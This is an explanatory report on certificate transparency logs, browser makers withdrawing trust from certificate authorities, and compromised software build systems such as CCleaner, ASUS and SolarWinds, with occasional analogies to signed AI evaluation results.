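The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A log with eight entries needs three hashes because 2^3 = 8, and a log with a billion entries needs about 30 because 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. Thirty hashes of 32 bytes each take up 960 bytes, while a list of all the entries' hashes would take up 32 gigabytes.

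A second kind of proof, the consistency proof, shows that the operator has only added entries and has not changed or removed any. Suppose a monitor saved the root when the log had six entries. If the number of entries is not a power of two, the log splits off the largest power of two that fits on the left, here four, so the old root was:

*R6* = H(1 ‖ *h0123* ‖ *h45*)

The log now has eight entries and a new root, *R8*. It supplies *h0123*, *h45* and *h67*. From the first two the monitor recalculates *R6*, and from all three it calculates:

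*R8* = H(1 ‖ *h0123* ‖ H(1 ‖ *h45* ‖ *h67*))

If both computed hashes match the signed roots, the first six entries are the same in both trees. If the operator had removed or altered *d2* in the meantime, *h0123* would be different in the new tree, and no single value would satisfy both equations. For a billion entries, this proof takes at most 31 hashes, and the monitor does not need to keep the old entries.

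### Split views and witnesses

Both proofs relate an entry or an old root to a root that the reader already has, but they cannot show that other readers have the same one. A dishonest operator could create what engineers call a split view by keeping two trees, one that contains a fraudulent certificate for bank.example and one that does not. The operator would show the first to the victims and the second to the bank's monitor. Each tree would grow correctly and pass every check.

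Two signed tree heads with the same number of entries but different roots would prove the fraud, but somebody has to compare them. In 2013, Laurie and colleagues wanted everyone who used the logs to "gossip", that is, to exchange the tree heads they had received. They left the method for a later document but still described the logs as "untrusted", meaning that nobody had to rely on the operator's honesty. Eight years later there was still no agreed method. The revised specification calls gossip an active area of research and says it is necessary "to treat each log as a trusted third party", a considerable retreat for a system designed to reduce blind trust in CAs.

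Witnesses are a more practical remedy. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last tree head it saw from a log. When the log produces a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and adds its own signature only if the proof is valid. Readers accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it. Suppose there are ten witnesses and readers require seven signatures. Two conflicting tree heads would need 14 signatures between them, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. Readers get this protection without contacting one another.

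Some newer logs already use witnesses, mostly for software rather than websites. Sigsum, a system for logging signed files, relies on witnesses, and witnesses have also co-signed Google's log of software for its Pixel phones. The network of witnesses is still young. Sigsum's tools let a witness fetch its list of logs from a central site, but the example Sigsum gives is a testing site. Browsers do not require co-signatures for certificate logs. Valsorda, an engineer who designs transparency logs, notes that the newer systems protect better against split views and that their users check proofs of inclusion instead of accepting a promise.

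Browser makers also require timestamps from more than one log, so a CA that wants to hide a certificate has to find several dishonest operators. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* says the company tests whether logs are append-only and "consistent from every point of view". Until 2022, Chrome also required a timestamp from one of Google's own logs, which gave Google a direct check on the others. By the time it dropped that rule, Chrome had begun to audit timestamps. Hardenize explains that this means verifying certificates that browsers have encountered in public. Google can therefore find out if a certificate in use is missing from a log whose operator promised to publish it.

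These checks make a split view risky for the operator. They work somewhat like gossip, but Google alone collects the evidence, so users depend on it to look and to act on what it finds. A more thorough solution may come from *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard that makes public logging part of the certificate itself. Valsorda expects it to bring websites much closer to the newer logs.

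### Browsers make logging compulsory

Chrome introduced the requirement in stages. In 2015 it applied only to extended validation certificates, for which CAs investigate the applicant more closely. In June 2016 Chrome extended it to all new certificates from Symantec, which had issued some without the domain owners' knowledge. In April 2018 Chrome extended it to new certificates from every CA. Apple has a similar rule. Firefox began to enforce logging on desktop only in February 2025, more than 13 years after DigiNotar, and on Android that November. Before then, Firefox users benefited from the logs indirectly because most CAs logged their certificates to satisfy Chrome, but Firefox would still have accepted an unlogged certificate.

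Chrome and Apple now require two timestamps on a certificate that lasts up to 180 days, and three on one that lasts longer. At least one timestamp has to come from a log that is in good standing when the browser checks the certificate.

For years these rules governed only how browsers treated certificates, so a CA could still issue an unlogged certificate if the customer accepted that browsers would show a warning. Some customers wanted this because logs make every name in a certificate public, including those of unannounced products and internal systems. DigiCert, a large CA, let them opt out of logging. Chrome ended this by requiring the CAs in its root store to log every certificate from 15 June 2026. DigiCert removed the option two weeks earlier and advised customers who need secrecy to use private certificates, which browsers do not accept by default.

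Enforcement can also lapse. According to Google's *Android Certificate Transparency Policy*, a phone stops requiring timestamps if its list of approved logs is more than 70 days old. Google accepts this so that new logs can come into use without phones with outdated lists rejecting valid websites.

The requirement has nevertheless had a large effect. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitor called Cert Spotter, writes in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) that certificates issued in error usually went unnoticed before the logs existed, and that the logs have since led browser makers to drop several untrustworthy CAs.

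### Logs that failed

On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter reported an error in Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert. The root it had calculated from the first 65,569,149 entries did not match the root DigiCert had signed. Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. He flipped each bit of its hash in turn and found that one flip produced a hash consistent with the signed tree. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed that bit before DigiCert signed the tree.

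Chrome retired DigiCert's Yeti2022 log because of one wrong bit. DigiCert could not sign a corrected root for the same number of entries, because two different roots for one size are what a dishonest log would produce. O'Brien (2021) explained for Google, in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, that the only other repair would have been to find an entry that matched the damaged hash, which is computationally infeasible. The episode is good evidence that the mathematics works, since a monitor with no special access found one wrong bit among 65 million entries, but it is less reassuring about the people and machines that run logs.

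Ayer counts seven logs that failed before Yeti 2022. In May 2020 DigiCert shut down another of its logs, CT2, because a flaw in its server software might have exposed the log's private key. DigiCert said in *Moving forward* (2020) that it did not believe anyone had misused the key. In 2022 two more Yeti logs had database failures that DigiCert could not repair, as DeBlasio (2022) reports in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*. Another flipped bit ended DigiCert's Nessie 2024 log in May 2023. In *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced the end of a further log after unrecoverable errors. After nine years of running a monitor, Ayer says that the proofs were meant to catch malicious operators but in practice have caught innocent mistakes.

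Websites kept working because every certificate has timestamps from several logs. When Chrome retires a log, timestamps it issued before a cut-off date still count towards the required two or three. If a certificate has one timestamp from log A and one from log B, and A fails, the certificate remains valid as long as B is in good standing. If B fails too, Chrome rejects the certificate and the site has to replace it. Removing a CA is far more disruptive because all its certificates stop working.

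Under this lenient rule, if someone had stolen CT2's key and signed timestamps for certificates that were never in the log, Chrome would have counted those timestamps towards the total as long as they carried an early enough date. Ayer argues that this does not matter, because the second and third timestamps are there in case a log fails. Only the timestamp from a log in good standing has to show that the certificate is public. In the worst case, then, a user depends on the honesty and competence of a single log operator.

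### A cheaper design

Running a log became expensive as the web grew. By 2025 Let's Encrypt was issuing more certificates in a day than had existed in 2013. Aas put the cost of its logs at close to a million dollars a year. Each log covered six months of certificates and held 7 to 10 terabytes in a database. An earlier test log had failed when it reached the software's maximum of 16 tebibytes. Monitors that tried to download everything overloaded the database, so operators limited how fast monitors could read. These limits slowed the detection of fraudulent certificates, which is the purpose of the logs. Several important logs also missed the 24-hour deadline for adding entries, and browser makers can drop a log for that.

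In 2023 Valsorda proposed what became the static log, which stores the tree in files called tiles, each holding up to 256 hashes or certificates. Full tiles never change, so an operator can keep them in cheap storage and serve copies from anywhere. Because each tile covers eight levels of the tree (2^8 = 256), a reader can collect the 30 hashes needed to check an entry in a log of a billion from about four files. A static log also assigns each entry a position in the tree before returning a timestamp, which includes that position. CAs wait slightly longer for the timestamp, but the promise it represents is much easier to keep and to check.

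MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* disputes the case for the change. The company, which runs a certificate search service, says it stores more than 18 billion certificates in one ordinary database for far less than Let's Encrypt's costs. It also complains that static logs can't look up a proof from an entry's hash. Costs are hard to compare from outside, since they depend on how many people read the data and how quickly. The missing lookup is a real loss only for someone who has the hash but not the timestamp, which already gives the entry's position.

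DeBlasio (2025) announced in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* that Chrome would accept static logs from March 2025, at first only if a certificate also had a timestamp from an old-style log. Static logs must publish entries within a minute instead of a day. DeBlasio also warned that monitors that could not read the new format might miss some certificates. By November, Chrome had approved static logs from three operators, and DeBlasio (2025) proposed in *Discussion* to drop the requirement for an old-style timestamp, with mid-March 2026 as the earliest practical date. Let's Encrypt stopped adding entries to its old logs in December, as planned in McPherrin (2025), *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*.

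Closing a log also requires care. A contributor to *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, a discussion among log operators, pointed out that some logs had gone offline before Chrome formally retired them. If several did so at once, browsers could keep accepting certificates that monitors could not read.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Even when the logs work perfectly, they can fail to alert anyone. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, runs a free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to translate website names into numerical addresses. Anyone able to impersonate the service could see which sites people look up and send them to the wrong ones.

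Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian CA, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said the certificates were for internal tests and that someone had entered the addresses incorrectly. Several of the names on them did not exist, and the certificate that Cloudflare reproduced was for a fictional company called TEST D.D. The certificates were false attestations with genuine signatures, because Fina had signed them without checking who controlled 1.1.1.1.

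Fina sent all 12 certificates to public logs, where anyone could have found them. It revoked five within 33 minutes, but the other seven stayed valid for between nine days and more than three months. Nobody raised the alarm until 1 September 2025, over 18 months after the first was issued, when someone posted about them on the technology forum Hacker News.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice Fina's certificates, since it operates logs and a monitor that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. It admitted to three failures. Its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses. Its filters were too crude for the huge number of certificates it legitimately obtains, so staff could not review them all. Because there were so many alerts, it had not switched them on for all its own names. Staff also misjudged two reports that outsiders sent through its official channel on 2 and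 3 September. The team noticed a message on a public mailing list on 3 September, and Fina had revoked the last three certificates by the next morning.

The damage was probably small. Microsoft included Fina in its root store, but Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not. An impersonator would also have needed the private keys and a way to intercept traffic. Fina said it had kept the keys in a controlled environment and destroyed them. Cloudflare could not verify this, but found no sign of misuse.

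Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky. Most software that connects to services like 1.1.1.1 does not require timestamps, so Fina's certificates would have worked with it even if they had not been logged. Chrome's 2026 rule would not have changed that, because it applies only to CAs in Chrome's root store. Cloudflare urged the makers of other root stores to require logging, and said it was working to extend the requirement to software other than browsers.

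### Who knows what should be in the log

A fraudulent certificate looks like any other entry in a log, and only someone who knows which certificates the owner ordered can reliably identify it. At Cloudflare that knowledge was spread across a large organisation, and nobody had turned it into a list that software could compare with the logs. Outsiders noticed the fraudulent certificates anyway, perhaps because 1.1.1.1 is famous and a small Croatian CA was an odd choice for it. The owner of an obscure site can't count on strangers to notice.

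A domain owner who finds a bad certificate in the logs still has to persuade the CA to revoke it, and the CA may be slow or may itself be at fault. The owner can use the logs as evidence but can't force the CA to act.

The same technique could cover other kinds of statement. Laurie and colleagues note in the revised specification that a log can hold any form of data, given some rule about what to admit. Suppose the evaluation company Alder had to log every safety result it signed. If a thief used Alder's private key to sign a result, Alder could find the forgery by checking the log. The hospital could also check whether Alder had ever signed a different figure for the same model.

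A false result would be much harder to catch. A bank knows which certificates it ordered and has reason to complain if somebody else obtains one, because that harms the bank. If Alder signs 2% when it measured 12%, the only parties that know may be Alder and the developer that paid for the test, and both gain from keeping quiet.

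## Browsers withdraw trust from certificate authorities, 2015–2026

Browser makers have more leverage over a CA than site owners do, because they can threaten to drop it from their root stores. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) run the root stores that matter most. Each sets its own policy and also requires CAs to follow the Baseline Requirements, minimum standards that CAs and browser makers negotiate in the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body.

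### Symantec's test certificates, 2015

Symantec had bought VeriSign's certificate business and owned the Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL brands. In early 2015 it accounted for more than 30% of valid website certificates. That September, Google learned that Symantec employees had made a test certificate for google.com, which Google had not ordered. Symantec investigated and reported 23 such certificates, which named five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera.

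Sleevi (2015) reports in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google's engineers then found several more certificates in the public logs within minutes. Symantec searched again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains nobody had ever registered. It worried Sleevi that Symantec had audited itself after a warning and still could not tell how far the problem went.

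Most of the certificates were harmless in themselves because they were for unregistered domains, which have no visitors to deceive. The rules had also allowed such test certificates until April 2014. But Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* dates the practice to 2009 and concludes that it was common at Symantec. Symantec fired three employees. Google kept Symantec in its root store on condition that it log every new certificate from June 2016.

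### WoSign and StartCom, 2016

The Chinese CA WoSign broke the rules deliberately. Cryptographers had found weaknesses in SHA-1, the hash function that many CAs used after MD5, and the Baseline Requirements banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by checking the start date in each certificate. The CA fills in that date itself, so it could evade the ban by entering a date in December 2015.

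Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* sets out the evidence that WoSign backdated 62 certificates to Sunday, 20 December 2015. WoSign's staff approved certificates of this type by hand, almost always on working days and with a visible dip at lunchtime, but the times on these 62 were spread over all 24 hours. Six of them also contained timestamps from public logs, made 10 to 28 days after the supposed start date. A CA adds these timestamps before its final signature, so WoSign must have signed the six later than it claimed.

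WoSign conceded that it should not have issued those six certificates, and blamed delays and a software bug. It also conceded that it should not have issued two others, which a researcher had obtained while experimenting with its system. It insisted that the remaining 54 were genuine. The evidence against those 54 is circumstantial, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for so much manual work around the clock on one Sunday.

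WoSign had also bought StartCom, an Israeli CA, in November 2015. Mozilla's policy required WoSign to disclose the takeover, but WoSign denied it had happened. From late December, StartCom's serial numbers had the same numerical quirk as WoSign's, and its quiet days moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday. StartCom then supplied SHA-1 certificates to Tyro, an Australian payments company. These were also dated 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. One appeared in a public log in June 2016, the day after Tyro's previous SHA-1 certificate expired.

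WoSign also issued more dangerous false certificates, for domains that applicants did not control. According to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, applicants could add any domain to a request after WoSign had checked the first one. One applicant who controlled a single page on the software site GitHub obtained a certificate for github.com. WoSign revoked it after a review the next day, but did not look for others like it. Almost a year later, WoSign still had not revoked a certificate that the same person had obtained for a university's main domain.

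In October 2016, Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced that Firefox would reject certificates from either company dated after 21 October. The cut-off again relied on dates that the CAs set themselves, so Mozilla warned that any further backdating would mean immediate and permanent removal. Google set the same cut-off for Chrome. Whalley's *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) explained that Chrome would accept older certificates for a while, but only if they were properly logged or belonged to sites on a list of known customers. Mozilla refused WoSign's offer to issue certificates only in China, saying that its users there needed trustworthy CAs as much as anyone else. StartCom stopped issuing certificates at the start of 2018.

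### Who audits a CA, and who pays

A CA chooses and pays its own auditor, and browser makers rely on the auditor's report. Browser makers require an audit at least once a year, usually under WebTrust, a scheme run by the accounting profession, or ETSI's European standards. In a WebTrust audit, the CA's managers sign a statement about their controls and any violations they know of. The auditor then examines records, tests samples, and issues either a clean opinion or a "qualified" one that lists exceptions. Auditors used to risk very little by being too lenient, as DigiNotar's case had suggested, but may lose a client by being too strict.

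The Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young audited WoSign. In April 2015, Google noticed that most or all of WoSign's certificates had missing or incorrect policy codes, and that some contained an advertisement in a field meant only for verified information. Google thought a competent auditor should have caught many of these errors. The audit also missed the flaw that let applicants add unverified domains. WoSign said this flaw was too technical for most auditors to find.

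Mozilla replied that a CA must disclose the problems it knows about, and that WoSign had told its auditors about some faults but not others. This division of blame seems fair, because an auditor who samples records can easily miss a software flaw that the client does not disclose, but should notice an error that appears in nearly every certificate.

Mozilla announced that it would no longer accept audits from Ernst & Young Hong Kong. The ban covered only that office, but it meant auditors now had something to lose by being too lenient. Four years later, Mozilla (2020) still described audits as one of the main ways it made sure CAs were secure and followed its policies. By then it was also checking auditors' qualifications.

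### Symantec's partners, 2017

In January 2017 a post on Mozilla's public mailing list drew attention to further suspicious Symantec certificates. Symantec had allowed four partner companies to check applicants and issue certificates in its name. At one of them, CrossCert in South Korea, employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's software, and nobody at Symantec had reviewed the overrides. Some certificates named domains that CrossCert had not checked, and others contained typing errors or gave the organisation's name as "test".

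Google said Symantec had wrongly issued at least 30,000 certificates, while a Symantec executive quoted in iTnews' *Symantec slams Google's TLS cert penalty measures* said the number was 127 and that no consumer had been harmed. According to Mozilla, investigators confirmed faults in 127 certificates, but Symantec had to review all of the more than 30,000 that the four partners had issued. Google's figure therefore overstated the number proved faulty. However, Symantec was relying partly on the partners' own records to show that the rest were sound, and those records were in doubt.

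Symantec argued in its defence that it had supervised its partners through audits. It pointed out that CrossCert had received clean opinions from Ernst & Young's Korean office for the year to June 2016, and that all 127 certificates dated from before June 2012 or after June 2016. But CrossCert had narrowed its audit to save money, so the audit did not cover every root under which CrossCert could issue certificates. Symantec noticed this only in 2017. Another partner, Certisur, apparently never had the audit that tests compliance with the Baseline Requirements.

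The audit of a third partner, Certsuperior, reported poorly trained staff, an insecure network and unauthorised people with access to the issuing system. Symantec made Certsuperior fix the faults but did not check the certificates Certsuperior had already issued. Mozilla also noted that a partner's bad audit did not lead to a qualified opinion on Symantec itself. A browser maker that read only Symantec's own audit report could therefore miss the warning, even if nobody meant to hide it. Mozilla itself had received qualified audits of Symantec for 2015 without objecting, and later accepted that it could not reasonably punish the company for those alone.

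### Removing one of the largest CAs

In March 2017 Google proposed to withdraw trust from Symantec's certificates gradually. Successive versions of Chrome would lower the maximum lifetime they accepted for these certificates, until the limit reached nine months. Chrome would also stop showing the company names in Symantec's extended validation certificates. Google considered showing milder warnings first, but decided against it because the browser would still have sent private data, such as login cookies, over the connection.

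In *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps* (Markham, 2017), a discussion on Mozilla's mailing list, Symantec argued that removal would be too disruptive. Symantec said it secured more than 80% of the world's online shopping transactions. Some of its customers had built devices that accepted only Symantec's certificates and would need new firmware. Others did not know everywhere they used the certificates, and estimated that planning a move could take months or even years. Symantec offered extra audits and the option of three-month certificates instead. One participant replied that Symantec was in effect arguing that it was too big to fail, and asked why more audits would help.

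Richard Wang of WoSign supported Symantec. He wrote that six months after the browser makers' decision, his company was still replacing customers' certificates. Website owners also complained to Google. One who had lost cheap StartCom certificates called the policy an attack on innocent bystanders. Others replied that once a CA has proved untrustworthy, nobody can rely on any of its certificates. The customers had done nothing wrong, but their certificates were only as reliable as Symantec's checks.

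Böck's *Symantec sells certificate business to DigiCert* (2017) describes the final plan as significantly milder than the first. Under the schedule in Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), DigiCert, which was buying the business, would take over issuing certificates by 1 December 2017. In April 2018 Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when compulsory logging began. In October 2018 it would reject the rest, except those from a few separately run and audited intermediate CAs.

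In the summer of 2018, Mozilla found that 3.5% of the million most popular websites still used Symantec certificates that were about to stop working. By the autumn the share was still well over 1%, although DigiCert was replacing the certificates free of charge, and Mozilla postponed the last step by one version of Firefox (*Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*). Browsers had stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, while Symantec's removal took about 19 months from Google's proposal. Symantec's size gave its customers more time to switch, but browsers still removed it from their root stores.

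### Entrust and later removals, 2024–2026

In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, another long-established CA. Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, listed violations of the Baseline Requirements, some of them deliberate, along with late incident reports and broken promises going back six years. Entrust had submitted two improvement plans, and Dickson found the second only superficially better than the first.

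Google was concerned about how Entrust would handle its next fault, and the company's record gave little reason for confidence. Google did not accuse Entrust of helping anyone impersonate a website. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes Entrust's chief executive telling customers that the events had "no security implications". Chrome left the existing certificates valid, which supports his assurance that they were safe.

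Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) explains that Chrome sorted Entrust's certificates by their log timestamps. Chrome accepted a certificate until it expired if its earliest timestamp was from 11 November 2024 or before, and showed a full-page warning if it was later. This method was better than the one browser makers had used for WoSign, because Entrust could not backdate a certificate without a log operator's help. Companies that used Entrust internally could override the block on their own computers. Certificates could then last up to 398 days, so the last accepted ones would expire by mid-December 2025. Mozilla's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* describes a plan to end website trust in two Entrust roots, which were by then listed under another CA, Sectigo.

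This kind of staged withdrawal suits a careless CA, because most of its old certificates are probably correct. It would not have worked for DigiNotar, whose forged certificates had to stop working at once.

Chrome used the same method against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, rejecting certificates they issued after 31 July 2025. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cited a pattern of worrying behaviour over the previous year. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, a post on the web certificate blog Unmitigated Risk, wearily described the news as familiar.

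A 2026 case involved a missed deadline rather than false certificates. Since 15 June 2026, Chrome has required roots in its store to serve only website certificates. The Spanish CA Firmaprofesional had seven intermediate CAs under its root for other purposes, such as timestamping documents. None had ever issued a website certificate. In its incident report, *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), the company admits that it twice told Google it intended to comply but never made a plan to meet the deadline. Chrome set a cut-off of 30 September. Firmaprofesional moved its website certificates to DigiCert's platform and decided to ask browser makers to remove its root from 19 October.

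Other removals are routine. Chrome scheduled three of DigiCert's roots for removal on 1 July 2026 under the same rule, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026). Firefox stops trusting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old, under the policy in Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*.

### Why revocation worked badly

Removing untrustworthy CAs does not protect users from a bad certificate issued by a trustworthy one. Revocation was meant to do that, but when a browser asked the CA whether a certificate had been revoked and got no answer, it usually connected anyway. An attacker able to impersonate a website can often block that request too, so the check tended to fail when users most needed it. Browser makers could have refused the connection instead, but then a fault in one CA's servers would have cut users off from every site that used that CA.

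The checks also harmed privacy, because they revealed to the CA which site a person at a given internet address was visiting. Investigators used such records to count DigiNotar's victims in Iran. Each check also delayed the page. A CA's answer could remain valid for up to ten days, so a browser with a stored "good" answer might accept a certificate that the CA had since revoked. Sites can avoid the privacy problem and the delay by fetching the CA's signed answer themselves and sending it with the certificate, but an impostor can leave the answer out.

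Chrome largely stopped making these live checks in 2012. It now receives a list of selected revocations with its updates, and Firefox has a compressed list that covers far more certificates. In August 2025 Let's Encrypt stopped answering live checks, citing privacy. Even a perfect list works only if the CA revokes the certificate, which WoSign failed to do for the university.

### Certificates that expire sooner

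A browser detects expiry by comparing the date in the certificate with its clock, so it needs no message from the CA. If a thief steals a site's key at a random point in the certificate's life and nobody revokes the certificate, the key remains useful for half that life on average. That is 199 days for a 398-day certificate and less than 24 days for a 47-day one.

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum adopted a schedule proposed by Apple, with no CA voting against it. The schedule also limits how long a CA can rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain:

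| Date of issue | Longest validity | Longest reuse of a domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

From 2029 a site will need at least eight certificates a year, which is practical only if software renews them. In 2017 Symantec said that few of its large customers had such automation. Organizations that still replace certificates by hand will probably have more outages from forgotten renewals.

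Short validity also makes a CA easier to remove. Google gave this as a reason for limiting Symantec certificates to nine months, since every site could then move within that time if Google had to act again. With 47-day certificates, a cut-off like Entrust's would take full effect in under seven weeks instead of 13 months. But a CA that checks applicants badly can issue a new false certificate every 47 days, so browsers would still need to remove it.

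### The power of the browser makers

A website has to work in all the main browsers, so any one of their makers can ruin a CA's business by refusing its certificates. CAs have no independent body to appeal to. In 2019 most CAs in the CA/Browser Forum voted against cutting the maximum lifetime of certificates to about 13 months, and Apple imposed the limit anyway the following year. Google also runs a CA, so it sets rules for its competitors.

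Some of those rules also affect software other than Chrome. Ristić explains in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* that a root in Chrome's store can no longer be used for email or signed software, even in products unrelated to Google. From September 2027, Chrome will also limit each CA to two active website roots, according to DigiCert.

The browser makers reply that no CA is entitled to a place in their root stores. Google weighs a CA's value to Chrome's users against the risk of keeping it, and any CA in the store can endanger every website. The browser makers also point to their openness. Mozilla published its evidence against WoSign and invited objections. In the Symantec case, it published the company's answers beside each charge and withdrew two charges for lack of evidence. Browser makers vary in openness, however, and Google complained in 2017 that neither Apple nor Microsoft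 announced decisions to withdraw trust in advance.

On the evidence, the browser makers used their power reasonably against WoSign and Symantec, after audits had failed to stop either company. The case for outside review is stronger when a certificate authority has broken a structural rule that the browser maker itself wrote, as Firmaprofesional did.

Browser makers' sanctions work because browsers check certificates automatically and a handful of companies decide which authorities to trust on behalf of billions of users. Nobody yet has comparable power over evaluators of AI models. If the hospital stopped trusting Alder, it would protect only itself, and Alder could keep selling its signature to everyone else.

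## Compromised build systems and signed provenance for software and models, 2017–2026

Browser makers punished CAs for vouching for websites they had not checked. Software publishers vouch for their own programs, but between 2017 and 2020 several unknowingly signed malicious code.

A publisher writes a program as human-readable source code, then converts it into a file that a computer can run, a step called the build. The build usually happens on a dedicated server, and the publisher signs the finished file so that customers' computers can reject altered copies. Stuxnet's makers had passed that check with stolen keys, but an intruder who changes the program before the publisher signs it doesn't need a key.

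### Genuine signatures on malicious programs

CCleaner is a program for tidying up Windows computers, made by Piriform. Intruders entered Piriform's network in March 2017, a few months before Avast bought the company, according to Cernescu's *Avast Shares Details on Last Year's CCleaner Hack* (2018). On 15 August, Piriform released CCleaner 5.33 with malicious code inside and a valid signature. Cisco's security group, Talos, was testing a new detection tool in September when the tool flagged the installer (Cisco Talos, 2017). Avast estimated that 2.27 million people had the malicious version, according to The Register's *Downloaded CCleaner lately?* (2017).

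Cisco Talos thought an outsider had probably got into the development or build systems, but could not rule out an insider. Only one of 64 antivirus products detected the file at the time. Avast told users that installing the next version would protect them. Cisco Talos advised them to reinstall their systems or restore them to their state before 15 August. This was safer because malicious code that had already run may have left behind something an update would not remove.

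A similar attack hit the computer maker ASUS in 2018. *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), by the security company Kaspersky, describes how ASUS's own servers delivered a malicious version of the update program that comes with most of its computers from June to November. The file had a legitimate ASUS signature, which Kaspersky thinks helped it escape notice for so long. More than 57,000 Kaspersky customers installed it. Kaspersky estimated the worldwide total at possibly over a million, while CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) estimates about 500,000. The attackers were targeting only some 600 specific computers, which were listed in their code.

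ASUS released a fix and a diagnostic tool in March 2019, about eight weeks after Kaspersky warned the company. Schneier on Security's *More Attacks against Computer Automatic Update Systems* (2019) reports that the same operation targeted six other companies and that the attackers used signed programs from three Asian software makers besides ASUS.

The most damaging case involved Orion, a SolarWinds program that organisations use to monitor their networks. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, dates the break-in to January 2019 or soon after. The US government attributed it to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. An Orion update in October 2019 contained the intruders' test code, and by February 2020 they had added a working backdoor, according to Krebs on Security (2021). SolarWinds then signed the compromised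 program and sent it to customers as a routine update.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis of a SolarWinds build server, found that the intruders' software replaced one source file during the build. The stored source code never changed, so a review of it would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the compromised update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The intruders then spied on a smaller number of valuable targets. Nine federal agencies were among the victims, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. The attack came to light only after the security company FireEye noticed intruders in its own network in November 2020.

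SolarWinds intended to sign its Orion update but was wrong about what the file contained. The signature was therefore a false attestation rather than a forgery, and better protection for the signing key would not have prevented it. At DigiNotar, by contrast, an intruder made the company's machines sign certificates that the company never meant to issue.

### The Microsoft key

The theft of a Microsoft key was closer to Stuxnet. When someone logs in to a Microsoft account, the company's identity system signs a token confirming the login, and the mail server accepts the token in place of a password. In May and June 2023, intruders signed their own tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the intruders to the Chinese government. They read mail at 22 organisations and in 503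 related personal accounts, including mail belonging to the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, traced the damage to two errors. First, Microsoft failed to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 as planned. It still replaced keys of this type by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether after a replacement contributed to a major outage that year. It had no alarm to alert staff that an old key was still in use. Second, the business mail service accepted the key, which should have worked only for consumer accounts such as private Outlook mailboxes. The service accepted both consumer and business keys because Microsoft had begun to publish them in one list without properly updating the software that told them apart.

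The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the forged tokens, through an alert that the department's staff had written. The alert relied on a log available only to customers who paid for a premium licence. Microsoft cancelled the key in late June, corrected the software, replaced its other signing keys and improved its monitoring. It also emailed the victims, some of whom mistook the warning for spam.

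Nobody has established how the intruders got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but lacked the logs to determine which was right. A company that does not know how a key was stolen cannot be sure that the next one is safe. In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key and told the Board so in November, but it did not correct the public statement until March 2024. The Board objected that customers could not judge their risk in the meantime.

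The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It had interviewed other large cloud companies and found that they used controls that Microsoft did not. Its argument about key replacement is a little less certain than it sounds, because although a key retired on time would have been useless in 2023, the thieves might have stolen its successor by the same unknown route. The case for separating the keys is firmer, since that check would have prevented any consumer key from opening a government mailbox.

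### Building the program more than once

A customer who receives a signed program cannot easily tell whether it matches the source code. Reproducible builds make this check possible. Engineers remove everything that varies between builds, such as the time of day or the order in which the computer reads files, so that the same source code and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit. Two people can then build the program separately and compare hashes.

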